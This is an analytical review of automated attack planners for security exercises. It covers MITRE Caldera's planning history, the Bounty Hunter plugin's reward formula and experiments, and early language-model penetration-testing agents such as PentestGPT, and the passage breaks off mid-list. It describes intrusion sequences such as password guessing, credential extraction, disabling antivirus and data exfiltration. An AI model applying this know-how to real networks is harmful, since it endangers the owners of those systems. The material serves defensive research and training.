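Caldera's planner searches every possible plan up to a fixed length. It makes no guesses about the network and assumes that each action will have the effects in its description. For example, a survey of the network adds one new computer to the planner's simulated record, although a real survey might find dozens or none. To save time, the planner never explores the same action twice, and when two actions have the same effects, it follows only one.

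For actions with unpredictable results, Applebaum and Miller describe using "hints" that state the best outcome. For example, the hint for a password search is that it finds a useful password. This optimistic assumption encourages the planner to look for information, since a search always appears to open up further actions. However, the planner doesn't account for how likely a search is to succeed, so it would rate two searches equally even if one had failed in every previous exercise.

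The evidence for this simpler planner is weaker than for the two before it, because Miller and colleagues had not run rigorous trials. They report that it took complete control of laboratory networks they had set up, and that it was more adaptable and easier to extend than the old finite-state machine. Other researchers added their own techniques, which the planner used without further changes. Miller and colleagues also warned that the number of plans to search grows very quickly with plan length and network complexity, so the method suited smaller problems.

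They also saw a problem with realism. The planner carries out the actions that earn the reward as soon as it can, but some real attackers wait. A group that plans to encrypt an organisation's files may first spread to every computer and then encrypt all the files at once, whereas the planner would encrypt each computer's files as it went.

### How Caldera stores what it learns

Later versions of Caldera keep information in a simpler form, described in *CALDERA* (Alford, Lawrence and Kouremetis, 2022), a demonstration paper for the planning conference ICAPS. Each exercise has its own store of facts, such as a username or a file's location, and of relationships between facts, such as which password belongs to which username.

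An action, which Caldera calls an ability, is a set of instructions with blanks. In the office, it might read "unlock room ___ with key ___". Caldera fills the blanks from the store, so an ability cannot run until the store has the facts it needs. An ability can also have further preconditions, called requirements. One requirement could be that the key belongs to the room, so that the employee does not try every known key in every known door.

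After an action runs, a small program called a parser reads the output and adds any facts it finds to the store. These facts may fill the blanks in other actions and so make them possible. If a search finds nothing, the parser adds nothing, and the actions that depended on the search remain unavailable. This approach to empty results is simple and fairly safe. A misread result is more troublesome, because the parser would store a false fact and Caldera would use it like any other.

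### The loss and return of look-ahead

Caldera 2.0 removed the look-ahead planner from the standard version. In the online discussion *Adversary Mode in Caldera 2.x*, a user asked about the change, noting that the old planner was available only as an add-on that seemed to work only on Windows. A developer replied that the new default planner was much simpler and just ran actions in sequence. The team intended to release a similar look-ahead planner later, but a redesign of the planning code had delayed it.

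Alford and colleagues attribute this to MITRE adding abilities faster than it could write the full descriptions that traditional planning needs. By 2022, Caldera came with nearly a thousand abilities, many of them imported automatically from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small tests that each imitate one attacker technique. Someone who knows a technique can turn it into an ability with little code, but describing everything the ability requires and changes is separate work.

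The form of the descriptions also makes it difficult to translate Caldera's abilities automatically into PDDL, the notation that standard planners read, according to Alford and colleagues. Much of an ability is written as plain data, but its requirements and parser refer to Python code. A standard planner also needs a list of an action's effects before the action runs, while the parser finds the effects only afterwards, from the actual output.

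Miller and colleagues had fuller descriptions when they were working on a translation to PDDL in 2018, but they still often had to use unnatural constructions to express important ideas about networks. For example, many planning notations assume a fixed set of objects, while an attacker keeps discovering computers and creating files. Alford and colleagues suggested that a program could learn the missing descriptions from the ability templates and the records of past exercises.

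In the meantime, Caldera's planners either worked through the abilities in a fixed order of priority or sorted them into "buckets", one for each stage of an attack. The buckets were a partial return to the finite-state machine. These planners still use discoveries, since a new fact can supply a missing detail that made an action impossible earlier, but they do not work out in advance which discovery would be most useful.

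MITRE later brought look-ahead back in the Look Ahead Planner, which Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues credit to a July 2023 post by Steven Gianvecchio, Michael Kouremetis and Andy Applebaum. *Mirage*, a set of slides by Kouremetis, Alford and Lawrence (2023) for the Black Hat security conference, describes how the planner chooses one action at a time, using rewards that the user sets beforehand and the discounted value of the actions that could follow. Bounty Hunter calculates future rewards in the same way. This kind of planner probably needs less information than a classical one, because it can work from just the kinds of fact that an action uses and the kinds it may produce.

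Caldera still uses the batch planner by default rather than the look-ahead planner, according to MITRE's *How to Build Planners*, part of the Caldera documentation. The batch planner runs every action currently available. In a July newsletter, MITRE (2026) reported that, nearly a decade after launching Caldera, it had contributed the software to the Apache Incubator, the entry route for projects joining the Apache Software Foundation.

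### Following the reward and trusting the facts

Looking ahead works only as well as the descriptions and facts it relies on. *Locked abilities and manual reward updates*, a documentation page for the Bounty Hunter planner, gives an example in which the Look Ahead Planner has a high reward for sending stolen files out of the network. The planner creates a folder to hold the files, compresses it and sends it out before it starts looking for files, so it earns the reward for sending an empty folder.

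The planner follows its instructions correctly and every action succeeds, but the attack achieves nothing because the preconditions for sending the folder do not require it to contain anything. The planner cannot detect this because it measures success by the reward.

False facts cause a different problem. Kouremetis and colleagues tested this to find out whether defenders could protect a network by deceiving an automated attacker. They compared the batch planner, the Look Ahead Planner and a "guided" planner that builds a graph of possible attacks and takes the shortest path to its goal. They tested each planner as a simple thief and as a more complex ransomware attacker. They ran each combination of planner and attacker three times without deception and three times with each of three deceptions, for a total of 72 experiments.

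One deception renamed files after the attacker had listed them, so its stored facts were no longer true. Another emptied the folder where the attacker was collecting files, which it would discover only when it tried to send them out. The third replaced the files with large, random ones to waste the attacker's time.

The deceptions hurt the planners' performance with both attackers. As the thief, the two more advanced planners were faster than the batch planner, but the deceptions caused many more failed actions. The large random files gave them more information to consider, which added significantly to their planning time. The advanced planners had the clearest advantage as the ransomware attacker, although the emptied folder stopped it from spreading to any other computer.

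A year earlier, Alford and colleagues had expected fake objects to be a particular problem for simple planners, which would try every false fact in turn. They thought a planner that looked ahead would be more selective. The later experiments suggest that being selective does not help much when the planner selects a false fact. Each combination had only three runs, so the results are better evidence that deception can work than of how much it harms each planner.

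### Starting after the break-in

Throughout this history, Caldera's planners have started from a computer the attacker already controls. This fits the purpose of testing how well defenders detect an intruder, but it leaves out surveying the network from outside and breaking in. The results from MITRE's laboratory networks therefore don't show whether Caldera could have broken into those networks unaided.

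Caldera is limited mainly by its planning. The project's own overview, the Apache Software Foundation's *Automated Adversary Emulation Platform*, lists a standard plugin with tools and techniques for gaining initial access, so a user can include such actions in an exercise. But according to lolcads' *Cyber Adversary Emulation* (2024), a blog post by Bounty Hunter's developers, no Caldera planner supported initial access or privilege escalation at the time, although Applebaum and Miller had listed several privilege escalation techniques among the actions that Caldera could perform in 2017.

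The developers also point out that Caldera's planners are deterministic, so repeating an exercise under the same conditions produces the same attack. This is useful for comparing products but a drawback for training, because people who have seen the exercise before may recognise the attacker.

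## How Bounty Hunter chooses its next action

Bounty Hunter is a planning plugin for Caldera. Caldera sends actions to computers and stores the facts that come back, while Bounty Hunter chooses the next action. lolcads announced the plugin in September 2024. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues posted the paper describing its model in December 2025 and have since revised the paper.

They designed the planner around four requirements:

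- It should pursue a goal without a playbook or detailed knowledge of the target, and cope when actions fail.
- It should cover the whole attack, including the survey of the network and the break-in.
- Users should be able to adjust the emulated attacker, for example its level of expertise.
- Repeated runs of the same exercise should be able to take different paths.

The last two come mainly from training, where trainees differ in skill and may have seen the exercise before.

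Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues judged that no earlier system met all four requirements. The existing tools they surveyed either lacked autonomy or covered too little of an attack. AURORA, a system that builds attack chains from threat reports, came closest on adjustable behaviour and varied paths. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues do not claim that the core of Bounty Hunter's planner is new, since other planners already linked actions through preconditions and postconditions and used rewards to choose between them. They base their case for Bounty Hunter on its combination of features, which they judged against requirements they chose themselves.

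### Knowledge, actions and goals

Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues write a planning problem as

P = (K, A, G)

K is the set of facts currently known about the target. A is the set of available actions, and G contains the actions the user has chosen as goals. Each action has a reward, a set of preconditions and a set of postconditions. When an action succeeds, Bounty Hunter adds its postconditions to K, which may make other actions possible.

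In Bounty Hunter, a goal is an action, such as taking the folder, whereas in STRIPS it was a condition, such as the employee having the folder. The planner has solved the problem once the goal action succeeds. Goals are easy to set because the user only has to pick an action from a list. But the planner has no separate description of what the action was supposed to achieve, so it can't check whether a successful action was useful.

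Bounty Hunter works out the order of actions by linking two actions when the second needs at least one fact that the first supplies. In an example from Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues, one action finds a folder of sensitive files, another compresses the folder, and a third sends it out of the network. The planner links the first two because compressing the folder requires its location, which the search supplies.

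The links depend on the kinds of fact that actions produce and need. For example, a successful search produces a folder's location and compressing needs one, so the planner can link the two without information about which folder the search will find, or whether it will find one at all. Because these links are the same on every network, Bounty Hunter can plan past an unknown result without inventing computers and accounts, which MITRE's early planners had to do.

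One shared fact is enough to link two actions, but an action can run only when the knowledge contains all of its preconditions. Suppose unlocking the colleague's office requires both the room number and the key. Reading the names on the doors supplies the number, so it has a link to unlocking the door, but an employee who knows only the number still can't get in. An action with missing preconditions keeps its score, but Bounty Hunter passes over it, however high the score, until other actions have supplied the missing facts.

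### The future-reward formula

Bounty Hunter gives each goal action a high reward and every other action a small base reward. Users can set their own rewards for particular actions, but they don't have to. The planner then calculates a future reward for every action:

f(a, d) = r(a) × gᵈ + max f(a′, d + 1)

The parts of the formula are:

- **a** is the action that the planner is scoring, and **r(a)** is its own reward.
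- **d** is the number of steps from the action under consideration. It starts at 0, so an action's own reward counts in full.
- **g** is the discount factor, so gᵈ shrinks as d grows.
- **a′** stands for any action that follows a. The planner calculates the formula for each of these, one step further on, and **max** keeps only the highest result.

The formula refers to itself, so the planner applies it repeatedly along each chain of links. It stops at a maximum depth that the user can set, or earlier if no action follows. The depth limit keeps the calculation finite when two actions supply facts to each other, forming a loop.

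Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues work through the three actions above with a goal reward of 1,000, a base reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.4.

| Action | Own reward | Discounted rewards of later actions | Future reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send out the folder (the goal) | 1,000 | None | 1,000 |
| Compress the folder | 1 | 1,000 × 0.4 = 400 | 401 |
| Find the folder | 1 | 1 × 0.4 + 1,000 × 0.4² = 160.4 | About 161 |

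At the start, the planner has not found a folder, so it cannot compress one or send one out, even though sending one out has the highest score. It can only search for a folder, so it does that first. If the search succeeds, the planner can compress the folder, which has a higher score than searching again. Once it has compressed the folder, it can send the folder out.

The planner therefore reaches the goal without anyone writing down a path. The goal's reward passes backwards along the links and shrinks at each one, so scores rise as the planner gets closer to the goal. The planner always takes the possible action with the highest score, so it tends to move toward the goal. Actions that lead nowhere near the goal score lower. With the same values, their scores never exceed about 1.67, the sum of 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 and so on.

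Like MITRE's earlier planners, Bounty Hunter plans only its next action. Its documentation page *Autonomous, reward-driven planning* describes this as repeatedly choosing from the actions whose requirements are all met.

When an action needs several facts, the score is only a rough measure of distance, because it is based on the shortest chain of links to the goal and ignores whatever else the goal requires. In one of the published experiments, an action scored 401 because it supplied one fact directly to the goal, although two further actions had to succeed before the goal became possible. A score of 401 therefore does not guarantee that the goal is only one step away. This did no harm in the experiment, because the planner needed that fact anyway.

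By default, the planner takes the highest-scoring action that can run. To vary the path between exercises, users can have it choose at random, with each action's chance proportional to its future reward. If the only two possible actions had future rewards of 401 and 161, it would choose the higher one about 71% of the time. Users can repeat a particular random run by fixing the random seed. Rewards can also reflect other properties of an action, which lets trainers make an exercise easier or harder.

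### No allowance for failure

The formula does not include the probability that an action will fail. Like Caldera's earlier look-ahead planner, it scores a search as though the search will find something. It also treats every later step on the best path as certain to succeed.

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explain how a planner can include these chances. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues cite their work as the source of the discount model. When the planner can see the true state s, the value of taking action a with t steps left is

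Vₜ(s) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₋₁(s′)

R is the immediate reward and γ is the discount factor. The sum covers every state s′ that the action could lead to and weights the value of each by its probability. A POMDP planner can't observe the state, so it does the same kind of calculation using its belief about the state.

Bounty Hunter keeps the reward and the discount but replaces the weighted average of all outcomes with the value of the best path after a success. If every action were certain to succeed, that average would have only one term, and the two calculations would be much alike.

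The office example shows when this changes the decision. With a discount factor of 0.5, going to reception for the spare key scored 25, and filling in the facilities department's form scored 6.25. Suppose reception has the key only 10% of the time, while the form always works. After a wasted visit, the employee can still fill in the form, but one step later, for about 3.1. The expected value of trying reception first is 0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 3.1, or about 5.3. That is less than 6.25, so the employee should start with the form. Under Bounty Hunter's formula, reception would still score 25, and the employee would go there first.

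But leaving out the probability often makes no difference. If reception had the key only 20% of the time, going there first would have an expected value of 7.5 and would still be the right choice. A failed visit uses up only one step, so an unlikely option is worth trying when its reward is much closer. The omission matters more when failures do more harm, for example by taking hours, crashing the target or alerting the defenders.

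The discount factor, γ, can be read as accounting for the risk that the run ends early. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that discounting gives the same total as assuming that the run may end after any step with probability 1 − γ, so a discount factor of 0.4 corresponds to a 60% chance of stopping after each step. This chance is the same for every action, so discounting favours short paths over long ones but does not favour reliable actions over unreliable ones.

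Because the formula uses only the best continuation, having alternatives also adds nothing to an action's score. Suppose one action opens a single route to the goal and another opens three routes of the same length. Both get the same score, although the second would leave the planner better placed if a later step failed. An expected-value calculation would include those fallback routes, as it included the form in the office example.

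Bounty Hunter also differs from a POMDP in how it handles information. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP doesn't separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because most actions do some of both. It can therefore assign value to a check that only reduces uncertainty. In Bounty Hunter, a fact is either in the knowledge or absent from it. An action that finds a new fact can score highly because it makes other actions possible, but confirming a doubtful fact adds nothing to the knowledge, so the formula gives the planner no particular reason to do it.

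Bounty Hunter's formula has no success rate, so the failure of one action can't lower the planner's estimate for a related one the way it did in the two-attack example from Sarraute and colleagues. The formula also has no separate penalty for making an attempt, and every action in the published example has a positive reward, so the score never favors stopping over trying another action.

Research on learned attack policies still uses expected value as its standard. *NASimJax* (2026), a framework for training such policies, defines the aim as maximizing the expected total of discounted rewards, averaged over different versions of the task and the possible outcomes within each one. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* uses a similar definition but doesn't average over versions.

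However, a planner needs far more information to calculate an expected value. Someone would have to estimate how likely each of the more than 1,700 actions in Caldera's library is to succeed on a network the planner has never seen. Bounty Hunter needs little more than a goal from the user. This trade-off seems reasonable for exercises on a test network, where a failed action usually wastes only a little time.

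### The empty folder

A planner that follows the reward can also go wrong when every action succeeds. In an example from the Bounty Hunter documentation, Caldera's Look Ahead Planner sent out an empty folder. It had five actions available: finding files, creating a collection folder, copying sensitive files into it, compressing the folder and sending it out.

The links explain why Bounty Hunter did not look for files first. Compressing requires a folder, so creating one is only two steps from the goal. Copying files into the folder supplies no fact that compressing or sending requires, so the formula treats finding and copying files as unrelated to the goal and gives them very low scores.

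Bounty Hunter uses the same formula and can make the same mistake. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of it, in which the planner compresses and sends a folder after collecting just one file.

The fault lies in how the actions are described, so a better search would not fix it. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues report that most of the actions they took from Caldera already had preconditions and postconditions, but such conditions can leave out what a person would take for granted. Anyone who adds an action to Bounty Hunter has to write its conditions, and the developers assume that this person understands the attack well enough to do so.

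### Locked actions and changing rewards

To prevent this, the developers let users lock an action, whatever its score, until another action the user chooses has succeeded. In the example, the user locked compression until the planner had copied files into the folder. With this lock, Bounty Hunter created the folder, found three files, copied them, compressed the folder and sent it out. It then stopped, whereas the Look Ahead Planner had kept collecting files after sending the empty folder.

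A lock stops the planner from taking a step too early, but does not lead it to take the missing step. Copying files still has no link to the goal, so the planner might choose another unrelated action if the score for copying files stayed the same. Bounty Hunter therefore automatically raises the rewards of the actions that follow each successful action.

In the Bounty Hunter documentation's worked example, creating a folder raises the rewards for two actions that need it: compressing the folder, and finding files and copying them into it. Compressing has the higher score but is still locked, so the planner finds and copies the files first. That unlocks compressing, and the planner continues to the goal.

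Users can also set their own reward changes. The documentation gives the example of APT29, a hacking group known for securing lasting access to a network before stealing data. A planner rewarded only for stealing data would skip the earlier stage. To imitate the group, a user can make the reward for sending out data rise only after the planner has secured its access. For the folder with too few files, Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues suggest slightly raising the reward for compression each time the planner collects a file.

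These rules bring back some of the human planning that Bounty Hunter was meant to replace. A lock works like a precondition that the user adds for one exercise, and a reward change steers the planner toward the stage that should come next. The rules take much less work than a playbook, since a single rule can fix the order of two actions and leave everything else to the planner. But the user has to foresee the mistake or notice it in a trial run. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that so many options could make the planner hard to configure, though they found that the default settings worked well in their experiments.

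### Decisions outside the formula

The developers left the break-in out of the reward calculation. At the start of a full exercise, the planner controls only the attacker's own computer. If the goal is to steal files, the quickest way to earn the reward may be to collect files from that computer and send them out. As with the empty folder, every action could succeed without the attack achieving anything.

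A separate part of Bounty Hunter therefore surveys the network and gains access to a first target before the reward-driven planner takes over. It uses short sequences of actions that a person has written in advance, each with conditions for when it applies. Bounty Hunter runs a sequence whose conditions match what the survey has found. It chooses its own way in, but only from these sequences, so this stage is more like a playbook than the rest of the attack is.

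Another component handles actions that need higher privileges on a computer than the planner has. Bounty Hunter first chooses an action by its future reward, then checks whether it needs those privileges. If it does, the planner tries to obtain them before running the action. The formula does not include this extra step, so an action that needs higher privileges can score as highly as one that could run immediately.

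## How Bounty Hunter handles failed actions, and what its tests show

Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues tested Bounty Hunter on a Windows network of two workstations and a domain controller, the server that manages the network's accounts. They gave the planner one goal, to forge a credential that gives an attacker control of the whole network. Its only other starting information was a range of network addresses to scan.

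Bounty Hunter could choose from more than 1,700 actions. Most came with Caldera, and the researchers wrote another 22 from a published description of an APT29 campaign. That campaign begins when an employee opens a malicious file. The researchers replaced this step with password guessing so that Bounty Hunter could break in without help from a user.

### The failed search for a password

Bounty Hunter scanned the addresses, found a login service, guessed a password and installed a Caldera client on a workstation. The reward-driven planner then took over. Its first action collected the names of the network's domain and domain controller. It needed an administrator's password to get any further.

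Bounty Hunter searched the script files on the workstation and found no password. It then chose a different action, extracting stored credentials from the computer's memory. This needed higher privileges than it had, so it first obtained them and started another client that could use them. The extraction produced the password, which Bounty Hunter used to collect the remaining credentials from the domain controller and reach its goal.

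This is substitution, because both actions can supply the same missing fact. The future-reward formula does not fully explain the switch, because a search that finds nothing leaves the score for searching unchanged. Something else has to stop the planner from searching again. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues write only that Bounty Hunter automatically chooses an alternative when an action fails. The planner checked what the extraction needed before trying it, so obtaining higher privileges was not a recovery from failure.

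The experiment had one reported failure, and the first substitute worked. It therefore doesn't show what Bounty Hunter would have done if the substitute had also failed, or if the planner had been unable to obtain the higher privileges. It also doesn't show the planner responding to failure in other ways, by correcting a faulty command and retrying it, gathering evidence about a doubtful fact, or abandoning a route on which every action succeeded but brought the goal no closer.

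*Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* describes another Caldera-based system, which instead compares error messages with patterns its developers have seen before, sorts each failure into a type, and applies a recovery strategy for that type. This can help when a command does not run properly, but it is less suited to a search that finds nothing, which may produce no error message.

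### What counts as a failure

Bounty Hunter can also count a search that found nothing as a success, because by default it treats any action that ran without an error as successful, according to its configuration documentation. Users can apply a stricter test to an action, so that it succeeds only if it gathers at least one fact.

The choice of test matters if users turn on an optional feature that learns from past results. The feature gives each action a success factor, which rises after a success and falls after a failure, and multiplies the action's future reward by a number based on that factor. Under the default test, the success factor of a search that ran smoothly would rise even if the search never found anything. The stricter test would correct this, but it would still count a misread result as a success, because the planner doesn't distinguish false facts from true ones.

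This feature partly makes up for the formula's lack of success rates. But it adjusts only the final score of the action concerned, so if a step near the goal often fails, the actions that lead up to it keep their scores. A POMDP planner can also use one failure as evidence about related actions, which this feature doesn't do. By default, success factors have no effect on the planner's choices.

### Varying the attack

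In a second experiment, the researchers gave the planner another way to collect the domain information, using an action that caused fewer alerts in their test environment. They ran the planner once with a preference for easily detected actions and once with the opposite preference, and each time it chose the action that matched. Here too the planner chose between substitutes, but it did so before anything had failed. The test shows that the setting works for one pair of actions, but not whether defenders would find the resulting attack harder to notice.

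The third experiment tested whether repeated exercises would take different paths. The researchers had the planner choose actions at random, weighted by future reward. They ran it 1,000 times with the default goal reward of 1,000 and another 1,000 times with a goal reward of 10,000.

| | Goal reward 1,000 | Goal reward 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Different sequences in 1,000 runs | 999 | 628 |
| Average number of actions | 15.58 | 5.16 |
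| Shortest sequence | 4 | 4 |
| Longest sequence | 57 | 12 |

A higher goal reward makes the planner more likely to choose actions that lead to the goal. Suppose the planner can take one useful action two steps from the goal, or any of 200 unrelated actions that score 1 each. With a goal reward of 1,000 and a discount factor of 0.4, the useful action scores about 161, so the planner has a 45% chance of choosing it. With a goal reward of 10,000, it scores about 1,601, and the chance rises to 89%.

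The count of 999 different sequences overstates how much the attacks varied. Every run had to include the same four stages: collecting the domain information, finding the administrator's password, taking credentials from the domain controller, and forging the final credential. The first stage had two versions, and the first two stages could come in either order, so only four sequences were possible without extra actions. At least 995 of the 999 sequences therefore included actions that the goal did not require.

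The planner averaged about 11.6 extra actions per run with the lower goal reward and 1.2 with the higher one. A sequence counted as new even if only one irrelevant action had moved.

Extra actions can still make an exercise harder, since trainees have to work out which activity matters. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues suggest that they could also help hide the attacker's goal. But trainees who have learned to recognise the four required stages would find them in every run. Actions chosen at random from a large library may also not resemble any real group's attacks, although users can restrict the planner to techniques a particular group has used.

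These runs add little to the evidence on failure because Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues report the length and variety of the sequences, but not how many actions failed or how the planner responded.

### Speed and further scenarios

The first experiment took about 12.5 minutes on an ordinary notebook computer, which also ran the virtual machines that made up the network. The survey and break-in took about 3.5 minutes of that time. More than 80% of the total was spent running commands and communicating with the Caldera clients, mostly waiting for them to check in.

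Bounty Hunter took about 15 seconds on average to choose an action, including the time to calculate future rewards for all of the more than 1,700 actions. That is fast enough for an exercise. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues think it should also be faster than human operators, but they did not time any.

The researchers then tested Bounty Hunter on two more scenarios. In the first, based on an operation by a group called FIN6, the planner had to collect information about a network, compress it and send it out. In the second, based on a different APT29 operation, it had to move from one computer to the domain controller. The researchers wrote three new actions for the first scenario and four for the second, added them to Caldera's library, and set the last new action in each scenario as the goal. Bounty Hunter linked the new actions and reached the goal both times.

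The researchers also added two ways of breaking into Linux machines through known flaws and confirmed that Bounty Hunter could find and use them on a vulnerable target.

These additions show that the method can be used for more than one attack. They are weaker evidence that it can solve an unfamiliar problem, because the researchers supplied a short set of actions that fitted together for each scenario. The researchers report no failed actions in either scenario.

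### How much of the path people wrote

Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues conclude that Bounty Hunter pursues its goal "without pre-written attack paths". This fairly describes what happened after the break-in. Nobody specified that the planner should search the script files first, or what it should do when the search found nothing. It selected a handful of useful actions from a very large library.

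It is less accurate for the break-in, where Bounty Hunter uses short sequences written in advance. According to its documentation page *Initial Access Agendas*, the developers used these sequences to make the attacker's behaviour at this stage more straightforward than if the planner could choose from every action.

Users can also assign rewards and success rates to the sequences, which Bounty Hunter uses to compare the applicable ones. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues argue that the break-in remains autonomous because the program checks for itself which sequences fit. But Bounty Hunter cannot combine separate actions into a new way of breaking in.

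People also shaped the rest of the attack by writing the actions and their conditions. Some of the 22 actions taken from the APT29 campaign were necessary for the goal. In effect, the researchers split a known attack into separate actions, specified what each one needed and supplied, and mixed them into a large set. Bounty Hunter still had to plan, because it had to find the right actions and put them in order. But the researchers knew beforehand that the set contained a complete attack, which a user facing an unfamiliar network would not know.

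An experiment without that assurance would be more informative. For example, the researchers could have removed the action that extracted the password to see whether the planner found a third source or kept trying actions that could not work.

Much of the published evidence comes from tests based on the same campaign. lolcads described one in 2024, as did another page of Bounty Hunter's documentation, *Emulating an APT29 Campaign*. In these accounts, the planner again received a goal and a starting point for its scan, broke in by guessing a password, and took over the domain. These accounts support the later paper's result, but they don't show how Bounty Hunter performs on a network its developers did not prepare.

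### A network without working defences

The researchers set up the test network according to the campaign's published instructions, which called for deliberately weak settings, including turning off Microsoft's built-in antivirus software. Common antivirus software detects and blocks Caldera's standard clients, so users of Bounty Hunter have to disable antivirus software and firewalls or add exceptions.

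Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that this arguably makes an exercise less realistic. They reply that other emulation tools have the same limitation, and that the users surveyed in *Red Team Redemption* (Landauer, Mayer and colleagues, 2024) considered a tool's ability to run without being disrupted by defences one of the less important features.

The first part of this reply is well supported. Landauer and colleagues installed nine open-source tools and found that most needed exceptions in antivirus software or firewalls. But trouble with these defences was also one of the main reasons tools lost points for their features. They also cite an earlier comparison of four tools, which suggested that most create too much suspicious activity to represent a skilled attacker.

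The experiment excluded cases in which antivirus software blocked an action or removed the planner's client halfway through. These failures would test the planner's ability to recover more severely than an empty search. A trainer may be quite willing to turn off antivirus software to keep an exercise running, but the survey result doesn't show how the planner would cope if the software were left on.

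The demonstration that comes with the released plugin is easier still. Bounty Hunter's *Initial Access and Privilege Escalation* tells users to give the program a valid username and password before it starts guessing. Users also weaken the target's settings and, on Windows, turn off its antivirus software. This is a reasonable way to check that the plugin's parts work together, but a successful run is not evidence that Bounty Hunter could break into a properly configured computer.

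### The comparison with other systems

Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues claim to have improved on earlier work. They support this with a table that rates 13 other methods and tools on the four requirements they set for Bounty Hunter. By their ratings, only Bounty Hunter meets all four.

The requirements draw on earlier research, including interviews, surveys of tools and experience from training exercises. But two of them, adjustable behaviour and varied paths, closely match the features the researchers consider new in Bounty Hunter. The researchers also did the scoring themselves and did not compare the systems by running them on the same network. The table therefore compares what the systems are designed to do, and a high rating does not mean that a system does it well.

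In rating how well Bounty Hunter covers the whole attack, Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues credit it with all 14 tactics in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which groups attackers' techniques by broad aim. This figure relies on Caldera's whole library of actions, but the successful attack in the main experiment used only a few of those actions.

The Bounty Hunter paper also overstates its case against offline planners. It argues that they cannot handle any uncertainty that arises during an attack, and it includes the POMDP method of Sarraute and colleagues among them, although that method does allow for failed actions on a single machine.

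Landauer and colleagues used a more independent procedure. They answered 80 questions about each tool, mostly by installing and trying it, and weighted the answers using a survey of 20 experts. Caldera, Metasploit and Atomic Red Team ranked highest. The study did not assess Bounty Hunter and gave less weight to the range of attack techniques, so its ranking does not confirm or contradict the table.

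The table also leaves out the Caldera-based system that sorts failures by type. The language-model systems it covers include the version of PentestGPT that suggested actions for a person to carry out, and a prototype limited to privilege escalation. The researchers' conclusion that language models struggle to plan with preconditions and effects therefore applies only to the systems they reviewed, and newer ones need to be tested separately.

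### Misuse and what the developers withheld

A program that can break into a network and choose its own next steps could also help a criminal. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues consider this risk separately for each main feature.

The Bounty Hunter paper argues that the reward-driven planner adds little risk because it relies on established methods, which Caldera's Look Ahead Planner already used. According to the paper, the features for breaking in and gaining higher privileges are riskier, since they could let someone without much expertise take over a computer. The public release includes only well-known and deliberately weak examples of these features. The paper adds that the need to disable defences greatly reduces the harm the plugin could do.

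The same limitation that makes the experiments less realistic also makes the release safer, as long as users keep the standard components. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could add better techniques and their own clients, but argue that this would take extensive expertise.

They are least concerned about the settings for varied and quieter attacks, because these only select from actions that already exist. This argument holds for each action separately but is weaker for the attack as a whole, because the second experiment was designed to show that selection can change how detectable an attack is.

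The developers withheld the APT29 actions they used in the evaluation. Withholding them has a limited effect because the campaign's attack steps are in a public emulation library, as the developer L015H4CK pointed out when announcing the project in *I implemented a new CALDERA Plugin*. Anyone repeating the experiment would still have to turn those steps into actions that Bounty Hunter could link.

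In the same discussion, a Caldera maintainer welcomed the new planner but objected to its ability to break in. The project's rules exclude significant break-in capabilities to prevent people from using Caldera for real attacks, and the maintainer wanted to investigate further before promoting the plugin. L015H4CK agreed that these capabilities were problematic. The developers released the plugin in their own repository and included the simple break-in examples.

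## Why language-model agents get stuck

Bounty Hunter can use only the actions that someone has described for it, whereas a language-model agent works without such descriptions. It is built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The user gives the agent a goal. The model writes a command, a surrounding program runs it and adds the output to a record, and the model reads the record before writing the next command.

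The model proposes whatever step seems to follow best from the goal and the record so far. It has no stated preconditions or table of rewards, but its training text included enough descriptions of locks for it to propose finding a key before opening a door.

With a language model, developers don't have to describe every action, a task that had pushed Caldera's developers towards simpler planners. An agent can also read an unfamiliar error message and rewrite its command. But the simplest agents have no separate check that an action is possible and no calculation that compares one route with another. They have to use the record of the session as both their memory and their plan.

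Some language-model agents choose each step by rereading the full record of their work so far. This works well on short tasks. On long ones, the record fills up with failed logins and fruitless searches, and details they still need, such as the target's address, may be buried near the beginning.

### From a written task tree to agents that act alone

The first widely known system of this kind was PentestGPT, which Deng, Liu and colleagues posted in 2023 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2024. Before building it, they tested three chatbots on 13 practice machines, which they divided into 182 subtasks. A person typed in each command the chatbot suggested and reported the result, without adding advice. GPT-4 did best, completing 71% of the subtasks on easy machines and 29% on hard ones.

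They also sorted the causes of 195 failed trials, some of which had more than one cause. The most common, found in 74 trials, was that the chatbot lost track of earlier results. The chatbots also tended to pursue the most recent task until they had exhausted it, and seldom returned to older tasks before then.

PentestGPT was meant to correct both habits. It used three separate sessions with a language model. The first kept a task tree, a plain-language outline that marked each task as completed, failed or still to do. The second turned the chosen task into commands, and the third condensed the output. After each result, the first session updated the tree, checked that only the lowest entries had changed, and recommended the task that looked most promising. The tree therefore kept a record of old findings and untried tasks. Deng and colleagues found that PentestGPT with GPT-4 completed 58.6%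 more subtasks than GPT-4 alone.

A person still ran PentestGPT's commands. In ordinary use, this operator could also fix mistakes in them, according to *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025). *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) lists correcting the strategy among the operator's jobs as well. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) concludes that human intelligence accounted for some of PentestGPT's success, though it was not clear how much.

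Later systems run their own commands, which makes them faster and cheaper to use but removes the person who might have noticed that the last twenty commands had made no progress.

### Two hundred failed runs

Some of PentestGPT's developers returned to the question of failure in February 2026. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng and colleagues considered 28 systems, found 10 that fitted their criteria, and tested five:

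- PentestGPT itself
- AutoPT, a single agent that moves through fixed phases of an attack
- PentestAgent, a group of agents that can look up documentation
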